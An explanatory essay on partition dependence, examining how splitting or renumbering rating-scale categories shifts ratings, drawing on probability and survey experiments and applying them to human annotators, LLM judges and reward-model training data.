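# Partition dependence in rating scales used for AI feedback and evaluation

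## How ratings reach an AI system, and what a scale can do to them

Partition dependence is a change in judgment caused by dividing the same range of possibilities into different categories. People who show it start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little, so a possibility gets a larger total share when it is split into more categories.

Psychologists established partition dependence with judgments of probability. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found it in five studies, one of them with leading experts in the field. In their account, people start from an "ignorance prior", which treats all the listed events as equally likely. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, give the example of a person who knows nothing about the ten candidates in a contest and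 so gives each a 10% chance.

Partition dependence matters for AI because developers learn much of what they know about their systems from ratings. Both people and language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, rate chatbots' answers. They use a response scale, which is a set of options with a certain number, wording and range. Changing the options can change the ratings even when the chatbots' answers stay the same, but only some of these rating changes are due to partition dependence.

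### Four ratings of one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a missed dose of blood-pressure medicine. The chatbot advises skipping it and carrying on as normal, but leaves out the symptoms that call for a doctor. Developers can use this answer in at least four ways.

A paid rater may see two answers side by side and choose between options such as "slightly better" and "much better". Developers add these graded options because a bare choice between two answers records which one won but not by how much. Statistical models of such comparisons commonly give each competitor a hidden quality score and calculate the odds from the difference between the two scores. In the version that *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) builds on, the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is σ(γ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)), where *s* is the hidden score,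 γ measures how sharply that judge tells competitors apart, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, giving even odds when the scores are equal.

A safety annotator rates the same answer for severity of harm, perhaps on a scale from "none" to "severe". "None" looks wrong because the missing warning could hurt someone, but the advice is also much less dangerous than a recipe for poison.

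The developer may also hand the answer to a language-model judge, a model prompted to score one answer on its own or compare two. The prompt often contains a rubric, written criteria that define each level or point. Numerical formats range from yes-or-no verdicts to percentages and custom intervals. According to *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers often pick a format for convenience and then treat all formats as equivalent after rescaling the scores.

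The last use of ratings is in training. Developers collect many prompts, answers and ratings, and fit a reward model to them, which takes an answer and returns a single number. A loss function penalizes the reward model for disagreeing with the ratings. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) describes the dataset HelpSteer2, which pairs answers with scores from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like those that scored high.

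The reward model learns only from the recorded rating, so a systematic effect of the scale can pass into the reward score that training raises. How much of the effect passes through has to be measured, and reward models also have distortions of their own. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that reward models scored the same content differently depending on its language, with English scoring lowest.

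### From an impression to a level

Before the annotator picks a severity score, she has some impression of how bad the answer is. This impression is called the latent score because nobody observes it directly. Suppose it falls on a line from 0 to 100, and her scale has four levels, or answer options: none, minor, moderate and severe. A threshold is a point on the line where she passes from one level to the next, and hers are at 20, 45 and 80. The medicine answer strikes her as a 48, so she marks it moderate. She would also mark a 79 as moderate, but a 44 as minor. Two answers 4 points apart can therefore get different levels, while two answers 31 points apart get the same one.

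The recorded levels are ordinal data, which means that only their order carries information. In interval data, equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees on a thermometer. An analyst who codes the four levels as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and averages them is treating ordinal data as interval data. The same is true of averaging normalized scores. Normalization, the usual way to compare scales, rescales each one so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum 1. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) normalizes scores this way, although it describes the familiar 1-to-5 type of scale as ordinal because nothing guarantees equal distances between its points.

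Survey researchers have measured some of those distances. Smith (1997), in *Improving Cross-National Survey Research by Measuring the Intensity of Response Categories*, had about a hundred Americans place phrases on a 21-point line. "Disagree a little" averaged 7.1, "disagree" 3.5 and "completely disagree" 0.8, leaving gaps of 3.6 and 2.7 points. This spacing is somewhat uneven, but uneven spacing may not always matter. *Ratings of Equal and Unequal Response Choice Intervals* (1980) compared equally and unequally spaced options in three experiments and found no difference in average ratings. However, the groups had only 32, 39 and 81 students, so the experiments could have missed a modest shift.

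### What happens when one level becomes two

Suppose raters scored 100 answers as 40 none, 30 minor, 20 moderate and 10 severe on the original scale. Comparable raters then judge the same answers on a new scale that splits "moderate" into "moderate" and "serious" and keeps the other levels unchanged. The relevant comparison is between the combined number of "moderate" and "serious" ratings on the new scale and the 20 "moderate" ratings on the original.

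If the scale only rounds off raters' impressions, the combined share stays at 20. The outer thresholds remain at 45 and 80, and a new one, say at 60, splits the 20 answers into perhaps 12 and 8. The normalized average still changes, although no rater has changed her mind. The old ratings, coded 0 to 3, have a normalized average of 0.33, while the new ones, coded 0 to 4, have one of 0.295. A shift in normalized averages is therefore weak evidence of partition dependence, which is a problem because much of the research on language-model judges compares normalized scores.

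Some effects of rounding do appear in that research. Jo and colleagues had five language models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity, sometimes allowing any number in the range and sometimes only whole numbers. Switching between the two moved normalized scores by an average of 0.146 on 3-point scales and 0.078 on 21-point scales. The shifts were larger on coarser scales, as expected from rounding. But rounding to the nearest of 21 evenly spaced points can shift a score by at most 0.025, so most of the 0.078 must have other causes, including ordinary variation between runs.

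Raters may also spread their answers over the options, as if each were there to be used, which would produce partition dependence. If raters used *n* levels perfectly evenly, each level would get 1/*n* of the ratings. After the split, the two new levels together would get 2/(*n* + 1), which is larger for any scale with at least two levels. With four levels, the share would rise from 25% to 40%. Real raters won't be that even, but their ratings may mix an impression with a pull toward equal use. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* similarly models a judged probability as support for the event plus a prior belief. If ratings work this way, the combined share should rise above 20, and every other level should lose a little.

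*How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* (Bogard, West and Fox, 2026) reports what amounts to this test on shares of wealth. Americans said how much of the nation's wealth each group ought to hold. They gave the richest fifth 27% when it appeared as one group and 48% when it appeared as three. Splitting the richest fifth also meant merging the groups below it, because both versions had five groups in all. A cleaner comparison kept the bottom half of the population whole and divided only the top half, into five groups. The top half's ideal share rose from 60% to 68%, a smaller increase but easier to attribute to the split.

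A scale can also suggest what is normal. According to *Response Scales as Frames of Reference* (Schwarz et al., 1991), survey respondents assume that the range of options reflects what the researcher knows about the world, with average behaviour in the middle and unusual behaviour at the ends. The middle of the four-level severity scale falls between "minor" and "moderate". After the split, it falls on the new "moderate". A rater who considers the medicine answer a typical lapse, and who puts typical lapses in the middle, will tend to rate it as more severe after the split. The two new levels would then gain answers from "minor" and lose some to "severe", so their combined share could rise or fall. An analyst who looked only at the combined share would mistake a rise produced this way for partition dependence.

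The numbers beside the labels also affect ratings. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports an experiment in which German adults rated their success in life from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the options were numbered 0 to 10, 34% chose a rating at or below the midpoint, compared with only 13% when they were numbered −5 to +5. "Not at all successful" seems to mean an absence of success when it is numbered 0, but outright failure when it is numbered −5. Partition dependence cannot explain the gap, because both versions had eleven options.

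On this account, splitting a severity level matters only if it leads the developer to renumber the scale. Going from 0–3 to 0–4 might do little. Numbering the five levels −2 to +2 would put a 0 beside "moderate", and a rater could take that 0 to mean harmless. Language-model judges may do the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, after conversion to a 7-point scale. They suspect the judges took zero as neutral. Renumbering a scale without splitting any levels should produce the same kind of shift.

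Language models also tend to give particular scores regardless of the text, which Asato and colleagues call scoring bias. When Kim and colleagues asked a judge to score answers between 6.2 and 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 5, the same judge gave the top score 78.9% of the time. A 7.0 on the first scale normalizes to 80 out of 100, so answers that would have earned full marks appeared to score a fifth lower. More capable judges tend to be steadier, but *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even judges whose ratings shifted more smoothly favoured certain scores.

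The result of the split test therefore depends on which numbers the new levels carry. Their combined share of ratings rises if one of them has a number the judge favours, and may fall if the renumbering moves a favoured number to another level. Changing the numbers while keeping the same division would reveal this bias. Asato and colleagues also found that the bias differs between models, tasks and score ranges, so a check on one judge is weak evidence about another.

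### Limits of the test, and of the analogy

A rise in the combined share does not prove partition dependence, even when the numbers are not the cause, because new wording can move the outer thresholds. In Smith's invented example, 55% of people agree with a statement, and the rest disagree or choose a middle option. Splitting "agree" into "completely agree" and "somewhat agree" yields 15% and 40%, so the total stays at 55%. Adding "slightly agree" and "slightly disagree" draws people out of the middle option and raises total agreement to about 59%. This happens because the milder wording appeals to people who would not choose "agree", even though nobody in the example spreads answers evenly across the options.

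Splitting a level at the end of a scale makes a worse test than splitting an inner one. Smith notes that some people avoid whichever option is last, so adding an option stronger than "severe" would tend to increase the number of "severe" answers. A convincing test would split an inner level, fix its outer boundaries in the rubric and randomly assign raters to the original or the split scale.

A deeper difficulty in applying the psychology to ratings is that annotators don't divide a fixed total. Someone who assigns probabilities splits 100% among categories that are all in view at once, and the same is true of shares of wealth. A safety annotator picks one level for one answer, and shares of "moderate" and "severe" appear only when an analyst counts a few hundred such choices. A pull toward equal use would therefore have to work across a series of separate judgments. This is conceivable for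 a person on a long shift who notices that she has not used "severe" all morning. It is harder to picture in a language-model judge that receives each answer in a fresh prompt, with no record of its earlier scores. In that case, the pull would have to show up in the probabilities that the model gives to the levels for a single answer.

The original effect is also less uniform than its name suggests. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes it as probably the product of several cognitive mechanisms that share a pattern of compromise between people's preferences and equal allocation. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the classic studies with 603 Americans and considered the replication mostly successful. However, the effects were weaker, and they found no consistent support in one of the probability questions or in the study of choices between gambles.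 Extending a result about probabilities to ratings of quality or harm requires evidence from ratings.

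## Probability experiments: how splitting a category raises its share

An early sign of partition dependence came from fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978; reprint 2012), studied trees for a car that fails to start. The trees had four to eight branches, including "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and a catch-all, "all other problems". One group of mechanics imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each of seven branches. Another group saw a tree that lacked three of those branches. This second group should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems", but they added too little. College students were as insensitive to the missing branches as the mechanics.

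Fischhoff and colleagues also split a single branch into two, and people then judged that kind of failure to be more important. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects, which suggests that the number of branches mattered more than their level of detail.

Neither result shows that people start from equal shares. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three other reasons why people underestimate the catch-all. Causes named in the tree may come to mind more easily (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust the tree to include everything important (credibility). All three depend on what the tree shows, so a better test of whether people start from equal shares would keep the list of possibilities the same.

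### Changing the question but not the possibilities

Fox and Rottenstreich ran such a test in 2003 with American undergraduates and business students. They asked some for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't, so people who start by treating them as equally likely start at 1/2. They asked others about the same event, but worded it as the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This brings seven days to mind, so the starting probability is 1/7.

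In the first experiment, 94 students answered this question and two like it, about a lacrosse league and a stock index. According to Ding and Feldman, 49% of the answers to the one-of-many wording matched an equal share among all the candidates, compared with 19% for the yes-or-no wording. To test whether the one-of-many wording makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 students whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the one-of-many wording had the higher starting point in this case, 71%. It also produced the higher average, 72% against 61%. But the medians were almost the same, at 71% and 69%, so the gap in averages came mostly from low answers to the yes-or-no wording.

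The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. Another 73 students read part of a recommendation letter that described K.T. as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. She was one of 100 applicants for ten jobs. The median estimate of her chances was 40% under the yes-or-no wording and 23% under the one-of-many wording.

In the last experiment, 144 students chose between $10 for certain and $50 if General Motors rose more than any other stock in an index of 30. The bet is worth $25 on average at even odds, but $1.67 at 1 in 30. Of those who read the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% of the others. Far more than 23% would have taken it if they had all believed the odds were even, so few students can have kept a starting estimate of even odds.

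Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* returned to studying explicit lists, because analysts often ask experts to assign probabilities to a complete set of non-overlapping events. Its first two studies found partition dependence for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. A company that asks for a sales forecast in ranges can therefore change the forecast by moving the cut points.

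### The linear model

Clemen and Ulu expressed the equal start and the insufficient adjustment as a mixture of two numbers in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. In simple form, the judged probability of an event A is

P(A) = w(n/N) + (1 − w)s

where N is the number of categories, n is how many of them make up A, s is the support that the evidence gives A, and w is the weight on the ignorance prior. A person with w = 0 relies on the evidence alone, and a person with w = 1 only counts categories.

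Suppose s is 0.2 and w is 0.3. The evidence then contributes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, however the categories are split. If the list has two categories, A and everything else, the prior adds 0.15 and the judged probability of A is 0.29. Splitting "everything else" into three makes A one of four categories and lowers its judged probability to 0.215. Splitting A into three instead makes it three of four categories and raises its total to 0.365.

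The model also accounts for what psychologists call subadditivity, in which people's probabilities for the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole. Suppose a forecaster's evidence gives support of 0.2 to a temperature below 10 degrees, 0.5 to one between 10 and 20, and 0.3 to one above 20. If she answers a separate yes-or-no question about each range, each answer includes 0.15 from the prior. Her answers are 0.29, 0.50 and 0.36, which add up to 1.15 rather than 1.

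Interior additivity offers a way to avoid the problem. If asked about a temperature below 20 degrees, the same forecaster would answer 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. Subtracting her 0.29 for "below 10" cancels the 0.15 that comes from the prior and leaves 0.35 for the middle range, which is its support of 0.5 multiplied by 0.7. Differences of this kind add up correctly because they no longer contain the prior. Clemen and Ulu based a correction on this property, and their preliminary evidence suggests that it reduces partition dependence.

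*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains where the weight might come from. In this model, people judge a probability by bringing a limited number of samples to mind and combining them with a prior that treats the categories alike. If a person starts as if each of four categories had already occurred once and then draws ten samples, the prior makes up 4/14 of the total evidence, so w is about 0.29. With 40 samples, w falls to 0.09. On this account, starting from equal shares is a reasonable way to handle limited evidence, but the problem is that those shares depend on categories somebody else chose.

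Some people may not adjust at all. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav found that people often solve conditional probability problems by dividing the possibilities into interchangeable events, crossing out those the information rules out, and counting the rest. The many answers of exactly 1/7 and 1/10 in the 2003 experiments look like the result of counting. An average weight of 0.3 could therefore mean that everyone adjusts too little, or that three people in ten count categories while the other seven ignore them.

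*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) gives some support to the idea of a mixed group. In its two studies, untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. A person torn between 1/7 and 1/2 could have included both, but the intervals still depended on the partition. The analysis distinguished two kinds of effect, one of which had to be described with a mixture of distributions. When the wording suggested the wrong partition, some people widened their intervals to include the probabilities from both partitions, so asking for a range can reveal a conflict that would not show up in a single number.

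### The replication

Ding and Feldman's replication lets us estimate the weight, w. They randomly assigned people to one wording or the other and gave each person all the questions in random order. If the evidence and the weight are the same under both wordings, w is the gap between the two average judgments divided by the gap between the two starting points. For K.T.'s job offer, that is 12.4 points divided by 40, or 0.31.

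| Question | Equal-share starting point: yes-or-no / one-of-many | Average judgment: yes-or-no / one-of-many | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM is the day's best stock in the index | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.47 |
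| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five gaps are in the predicted direction. But the weights range from 0.04 to 0.47, and those for the two weather questions differ by a factor of three, so no single value of w describes the participants.

The evidence for the smaller gaps is also weak. Ding and Feldman found a difference on the lacrosse question with a test based on the ranking of answers, but not with one based on averages. Neither test showed a difference on the stock question. The bet result did not replicate either. The bet was taken by 21% of participants under the yes-or-no wording and 24% under the other, a difference that chance could easily explain and that was opposite to the predicted direction. Fox and Rottenstreich had paid some participants according to their choices, whereas the replication's bet was hypothetical, which may have affected the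 result. Only the job question had an effect about as large as the original.

Ding and Feldman's verdict that the replication was mostly successful depends on a decision they made after seeing the data. Their plan required support in three of the four studies, but it did not specify how to score the study that contained three questions. They counted that study as a success because two of the three questions replicated the effect. Had they required all three, only two of the four studies would have succeeded, and their rule would have classed the result as mixed.

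The small weights are consistent with the theory, because a wording can change people's starting point only if they accept the division it suggests, and many did not. On the Sunday question, 34% of those who read the yes-or-no wording answered within five points of 1/7. On the stock question, 41% answered within five points of 1/30 under either wording. These people had apparently counted the days or the stocks themselves. If so, the implied weights underestimate how strongly people rely on equal shares once they have a partition in mind. A response scale shows raters its categories, so they should be less likely to supply their own.

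### What knowledge changes

If the prior fills in for missing evidence, people who know more should depend on it less. Two of the five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that partition dependence fell as knowledge of the subject grew. A 2006 study by See, Fox and Rottenstreich examined learning directly. The pull toward equal shares is stronger in people who know less about the task or feel less confident while learning it. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* attributes this to their having fewer samples to weigh against the prior.

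In *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) also found partition dependence when people divided money among beneficiaries and when they chose from a menu. The effect was weaker in people with more experience telling the options apart and in people with stronger preferences.

Expertise doesn't always prevent the bias, though. The experts who showed it in Fox and Clemen's last study work in decision analysis, the discipline that designs these lists, but knowing how to elicit probabilities is evidently different from knowing how likely an event is. Familiarity with the subject doesn't always prevent the bias either. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of a college community divided aid among income brackets. The college had been debating its aid policy, and many participants received aid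 themselves. They gave more to poorer households, but the arbitrary brackets still changed how much went to households earning $75,000 or less.

K.T.'s letter may show why information sometimes fails to help. The implied weight for the question about her job offer was twice that for the Sunday question, even though the letter gave people relevant details, such as "bright" and "set in her ways". Those details are hard to turn into a percentage. A safety annotator has the same difficulty when she knows exactly what is wrong with an answer but not whether to rate it moderate or severe.

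### Whether the list is evidence

A sceptic can object that people whose estimates follow a list's categories are learning from the list. If an engineer gives the fuel system two branches, a reader who knows little about cars may sensibly conclude that fuel systems often fail. Respondents can take similar hints from the hours offered as answers in a survey about television. The apparent bias would then be a fair inference about what the list's author knows.

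This objection is much weaker for the 2003 experiments, because both wordings concern the same seven days and neither comes with a list. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day could still hint that Sunday is special. Fox and Clemen considered other explanations for their own results, including unclear categories, the greater prominence of named events and participants' wish to give the answers the researcher seems to want. They concluded that these factors could not fully account for partition dependence, so the factors may still account for part of it.

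The objection is stronger for rating scales. A safety team that puts two levels in the middle of a severity scale probably expects many answers to fall there, and a new annotator would be right to infer this. Whether annotators make that inference or start from equal shares out of habit, they place a larger share of the same answers in the middle. Telling them that the team chose the levels for convenience should stop the inference, but it may do little about the habit.

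### What the model predicts for ratings

The severity scale from the previous section had four levels, and "moderate" received 20 of 100 ratings. Suppose raters treat levels the way participants in these experiments treated events, with w at 0.3. Splitting "moderate" in two raises its share of the prior from 1/4 to 2/5. The two new levels' combined share of ratings should therefore rise by 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5 percentage points, to 24.5%. Each of the other levels should lose 1.5 points.

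A shift of 4.5 points is easy to miss, because a comparison would need about 1,300 independent ratings on each scale to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The shift should be smaller on finer scales. For example, splitting one level of a ten-level scale would add only 2.5 points.

The closest parallel to the 2003 experiments would compare a yes-or-no question with a full scale. Suppose the evidence alone would put 10% of answers in "severe". A rater answering yes or no starts from 1/2, and the model predicts that she will mark 22% of answers as severe. With four levels to choose from, she starts from 1/4 and should mark 14.5% as severe. A developer who switched from the yes-or-no question to the scale would see the share of answers marked severe fall by about a third, even if the chatbot had not changed.

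These figures do not account for the fact that raters have no fixed total to divide, unlike the people who allocate money, choices or belief in Fox, Bardolet and Lieb's *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (2005). An experiment in which people picked several candies from three bowls is closer to a series of separate ratings. Participants spread their picks across the bowls as well as across the types of candy. One later team could not reproduce the effect in children or adults, but another, which included Feldman, reproduced it.

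Given the research on knowledge, the extra "moderate" and "serious" ratings should come mainly from answers that raters find hard to classify, and more from new annotators than from experienced ones. A recipe for poison should get the same rating before and after the split, because the evidence is clear enough that the prior has little effect.

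## Survey experiments on the range, numbering and count of answer options

Survey experiments offer a first check on these predictions, and the best-known one concerns television.

### Television hours

Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. Everybody chose from six options, but half the people saw a list in which only the last option covered more than 2½ hours, and the other half saw a list in which five of the six did. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, give the full results:

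| Low list | Share | High list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

On the low list, 16.2% of people reported watching more than 2½ hours. On the high list, 37.5% did.

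The linear model from the probability experiments, w(n/N) + (1 − w)s, can match both figures. Viewing above 2½ hours takes up 1/6 of the options on the low list and 5/6 on the high list, so the gap of 21.3 percentage points must equal w × 4/6. That makes w about 0.32, and s then comes out at about 0.16:

- low list: 0.32 × 1/6 + 0.68 × 0.16 ≈ 16.2%
- high list: 0.32 × 5/6 + 0.68 × 0.16 ≈ 37.5%

The original researchers did not make this calculation. It is weak support for the model, because a formula with two unknowns can match almost any two percentages. With so few people, w could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.54.

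If each of the six options starts with an equal share and w is 0.32, each should get at least 0.32/6, or 5.3%, of the answers. At least ten of the 64 people who saw the high list should therefore have chosen one of its top three options, but only four did. A weight of 0.10 would allow a number that low, but it would explain less than a third of the 21-point gap.

Schwarz's own explanation is that people treat the list as information and take its middle as typical. They rely on the list because they don't remember each evening's television separately, so they estimate their viewing instead of counting it. On the high list, 3 hours looks ordinary. This explanation fits the two totals as well as the linear model does, and it better accounts for the nearly empty options at the top, since few people would think of themselves as extreme viewers.

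People do learn from such lists. Those who had used the low list later said that television was more important to their leisure time, presumably because their answers had put them near the top of the list. In a related experiment, experienced physicians were more likely to suspect a serious condition when a patient reported a symptom "twice a week" on a low-frequency list than on a high-frequency one. An ignorance prior predicts neither result. However, the television viewers may have drawn their conclusion only after choosing an option, so the television result doesn't prove that the same inference guided their choice.

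Other findings fit both explanations. Schwarz and Hippler note that the list matters more when people report on somebody else's behaviour, and that its effect disappears when they can refresh their memory with a programme guide. People with little information should rely more both on hints from the list and on equal shares.

An experiment could separate the explanations by telling half the respondents that a computer had picked the time ranges at random. In this group, the 21-point gap should vanish if people use the list as information and remain if they start from equal shares. With about 130 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap's disappearance. A remaining gap would be harder to interpret, because people may be unable to ignore the ranges even when they know that the ranges carry no information.

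A second experiment could keep the hint about the typical viewer constant and change only how the options divide the range. One list would have five options: up to 1 hour, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and more than 4. The other would split "1 to 2" and "3 to 4" into half-hours. Both lists have the same ends and middle, so respondents should infer much the same typical viewer from each. Splitting the two ranges raises their share of the options from 2/5 to 4/7. With w at 0.32, their combined share of answers should rise by 5.5 percentage points, whereas Schwarz's explanation predicts little change. Detecting a rise that small would take about 1,300 people per list.

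### The numbers beside the options

In the German survey on success in life, where only the numbering differed, Schwarz and colleagues found an average of 6.4 on the scale from 0 to 10 and 7.3 on the scale from −5 to +5, after recoding it to run from 0 to 10. Only 4% of people given the signed scale chose a negative number, while 14% of those given the other scale chose one of the matching numbers from 0 to 4. Nearly all answers on the signed scale therefore fell on six of its eleven levels.

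Schwarz and colleagues tested whether the signed scale raises ratings because people dislike giving themselves a negative mark. They had 101 students fill in an anonymous questionnaire, with half rating their own success and half rating their parents'. The signed scale raised ratings of the students' own success from 5.96 to 7.38 and ratings of their parents' success from 7.04 to 8.13. If that dislike explained the effect, the increase should have been reliably larger for the students' own success, but the analysis showed no such difference.

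Numbering can mislead people who read ratings as well as those who give them. In a further experiment, with only 22 students, the students read another person's rating of his satisfaction with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits if he had marked −4 on the signed scale, but 1.0 if he had marked 1, the same position, on the scale from 0 to 10.

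Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007), in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, extended the work to web surveys. In their two experiments, numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers toward the positive end. Jo and colleagues cite this result as a reason for trying signed scales on language models. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad also varied the scale's colours, and concluded that people have trouble using scales and so look for meaning even in incidental features. Verbal labels seem to reduce the problem. In Toepoel and Dillman's *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys* (2011), changing the numbers and shading at the ends of a five-point scale affected answers only when the options in between had no verbal labels.

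Studies disagree on the direction of the numbering effect. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1995), which had people rate six politicians by mail and by telephone, reproduced the earlier finding that ratings are higher on scales that include negative numbers. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) found the reverse in answers from 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who had rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When the question was about people in the world, 71% chose a number below the midpoint on the scale from 0 to 10, compared with 82% on the scale from −5 to +5. Averages were lower on the −5 to +5 scale for all five questions, by a modest 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

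The two results may have a common cause. If a minus sign turns "not much good" into "actual harm", people will avoid it when they describe their own lives and favour it when they describe a threat. But this doesn't explain a 1995 experiment, described by Bottoni and Aizpurua, in which O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues asked how entertaining television adverts were compared with the programmes. The ends of that scale were clear opposites, "much less" and "much more", and answers still moved up when the low end had negative numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua suspect that the emotional weight of climate change accounts for the difference, but they had no questions on other topics to test this.

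We can't safely predict which way a scale with negative and positive numbers will shift ratings of a new quality, such as the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer. Schwarz and colleagues advise matching the numbers to the quality. Harm is unipolar, running from none to severe, so its numbers should start at 0 and go up.

### Ratings given in a series

The television viewers answered once, so none of them could have been spreading answers over the options. A paid annotator may rate hundreds of chatbot answers in a row, and she can compare each with those she has already seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci built a theory of ratings on such comparisons, known as range-frequency theory. As Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, states it, the judgment J of an item is a compromise between two numbers:

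J = aR + (1 − a)F

R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the series, scaled from 0 to 1. F is the share of items that rank below it, and a is the weight on R. The rater then converts J into a level, with each level covering an equal part of J's range.

F pulls raters toward using all the levels equally often. If a were 0, a rater with four levels would give the bottom level to the lowest quarter of the items, the next level to the next quarter, and so on. If a were 1, ratings would depend only on each item's distance from the extremes, and some levels might hardly be used.

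The chatbot's advice about a missed dose struck the annotator as a 48 on a line from 0 to 100. Suppose that the mildest answer in her batch is at 0 and the worst at 100, so R is 0.48, and that a is 0.5. In a batch of mostly harmless answers, 80% might rank below the advice. J is then 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64, which falls in the third of four equal slices, "moderate". In a batch from an attack on the chatbot's safeguards, perhaps only 20% rank below it, so J is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, which falls in the second slice, "minor".

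Parducci tested the theory by having people turn over cards to win small sums of money and rate their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. Wins ranged from 1 to 21 cents in the first group, where large wins were the most common, and from 7 to 27 cents in the second, where small wins were the most common. The average win was 14 cents in both groups, but the mean rating was 4.5 in the first and 3.4 in the second. With a set to 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

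It also predicts that a better top prize can make people less satisfied. If half of the first group's 21-cent wins became 30-cent wins, the average rating should fall to 4.0, because every other win would sit lower in the range. By the same logic, a few catastrophic answers in an annotator's batch would make the rest look milder.

Parducci also collected ten published comparisons, on subjects such as the sizes of squares and the sweetness of drinks. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating when high items were common than when low ones were. The differences ranged from 11% to 42% of the scale. The linear model does not include this effect, because its prior depends only on the list of options, not on the other items the rater has seen.

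Range-frequency theory does, however, explain how a tendency to use all levels equally could operate across separate judgments. When a is 0, the theory implies that raters use every level equally often, whatever the labels mean, so splitting one of four levels in two would raise its combined share from 25% to 40%. Raters are unlikely to show the full effect when each level has a written definition. "Moderate" harm has a meaning of its own, unlike a 4 for the size of a square, and a good rubric should keep raters' thresholds closer to that meaning.

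### How many levels to offer

Researchers have disagreed for a century about how many levels a rating scale should have. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, cite a 1971 study that concluded two or three levels were enough and a 1960 study that favoured more than 20.

Their own experiment compared eleven scales on the same task. A group of 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, rated five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they knew. They did so on scales with every number of levels from 2 to 11, and once more with any number from 0 to 100. Within three weeks, 129 of them repeated the whole questionnaire. Preston and Colman measured how closely the two sets of ratings agreed, how well they matched an overall rating of the shop or restaurant, and what people thought of each scale:

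| Levels | Correlation between first and second ratings | Correlation with overall rating | "Quick to use", 0–100 | Let people express their feelings, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

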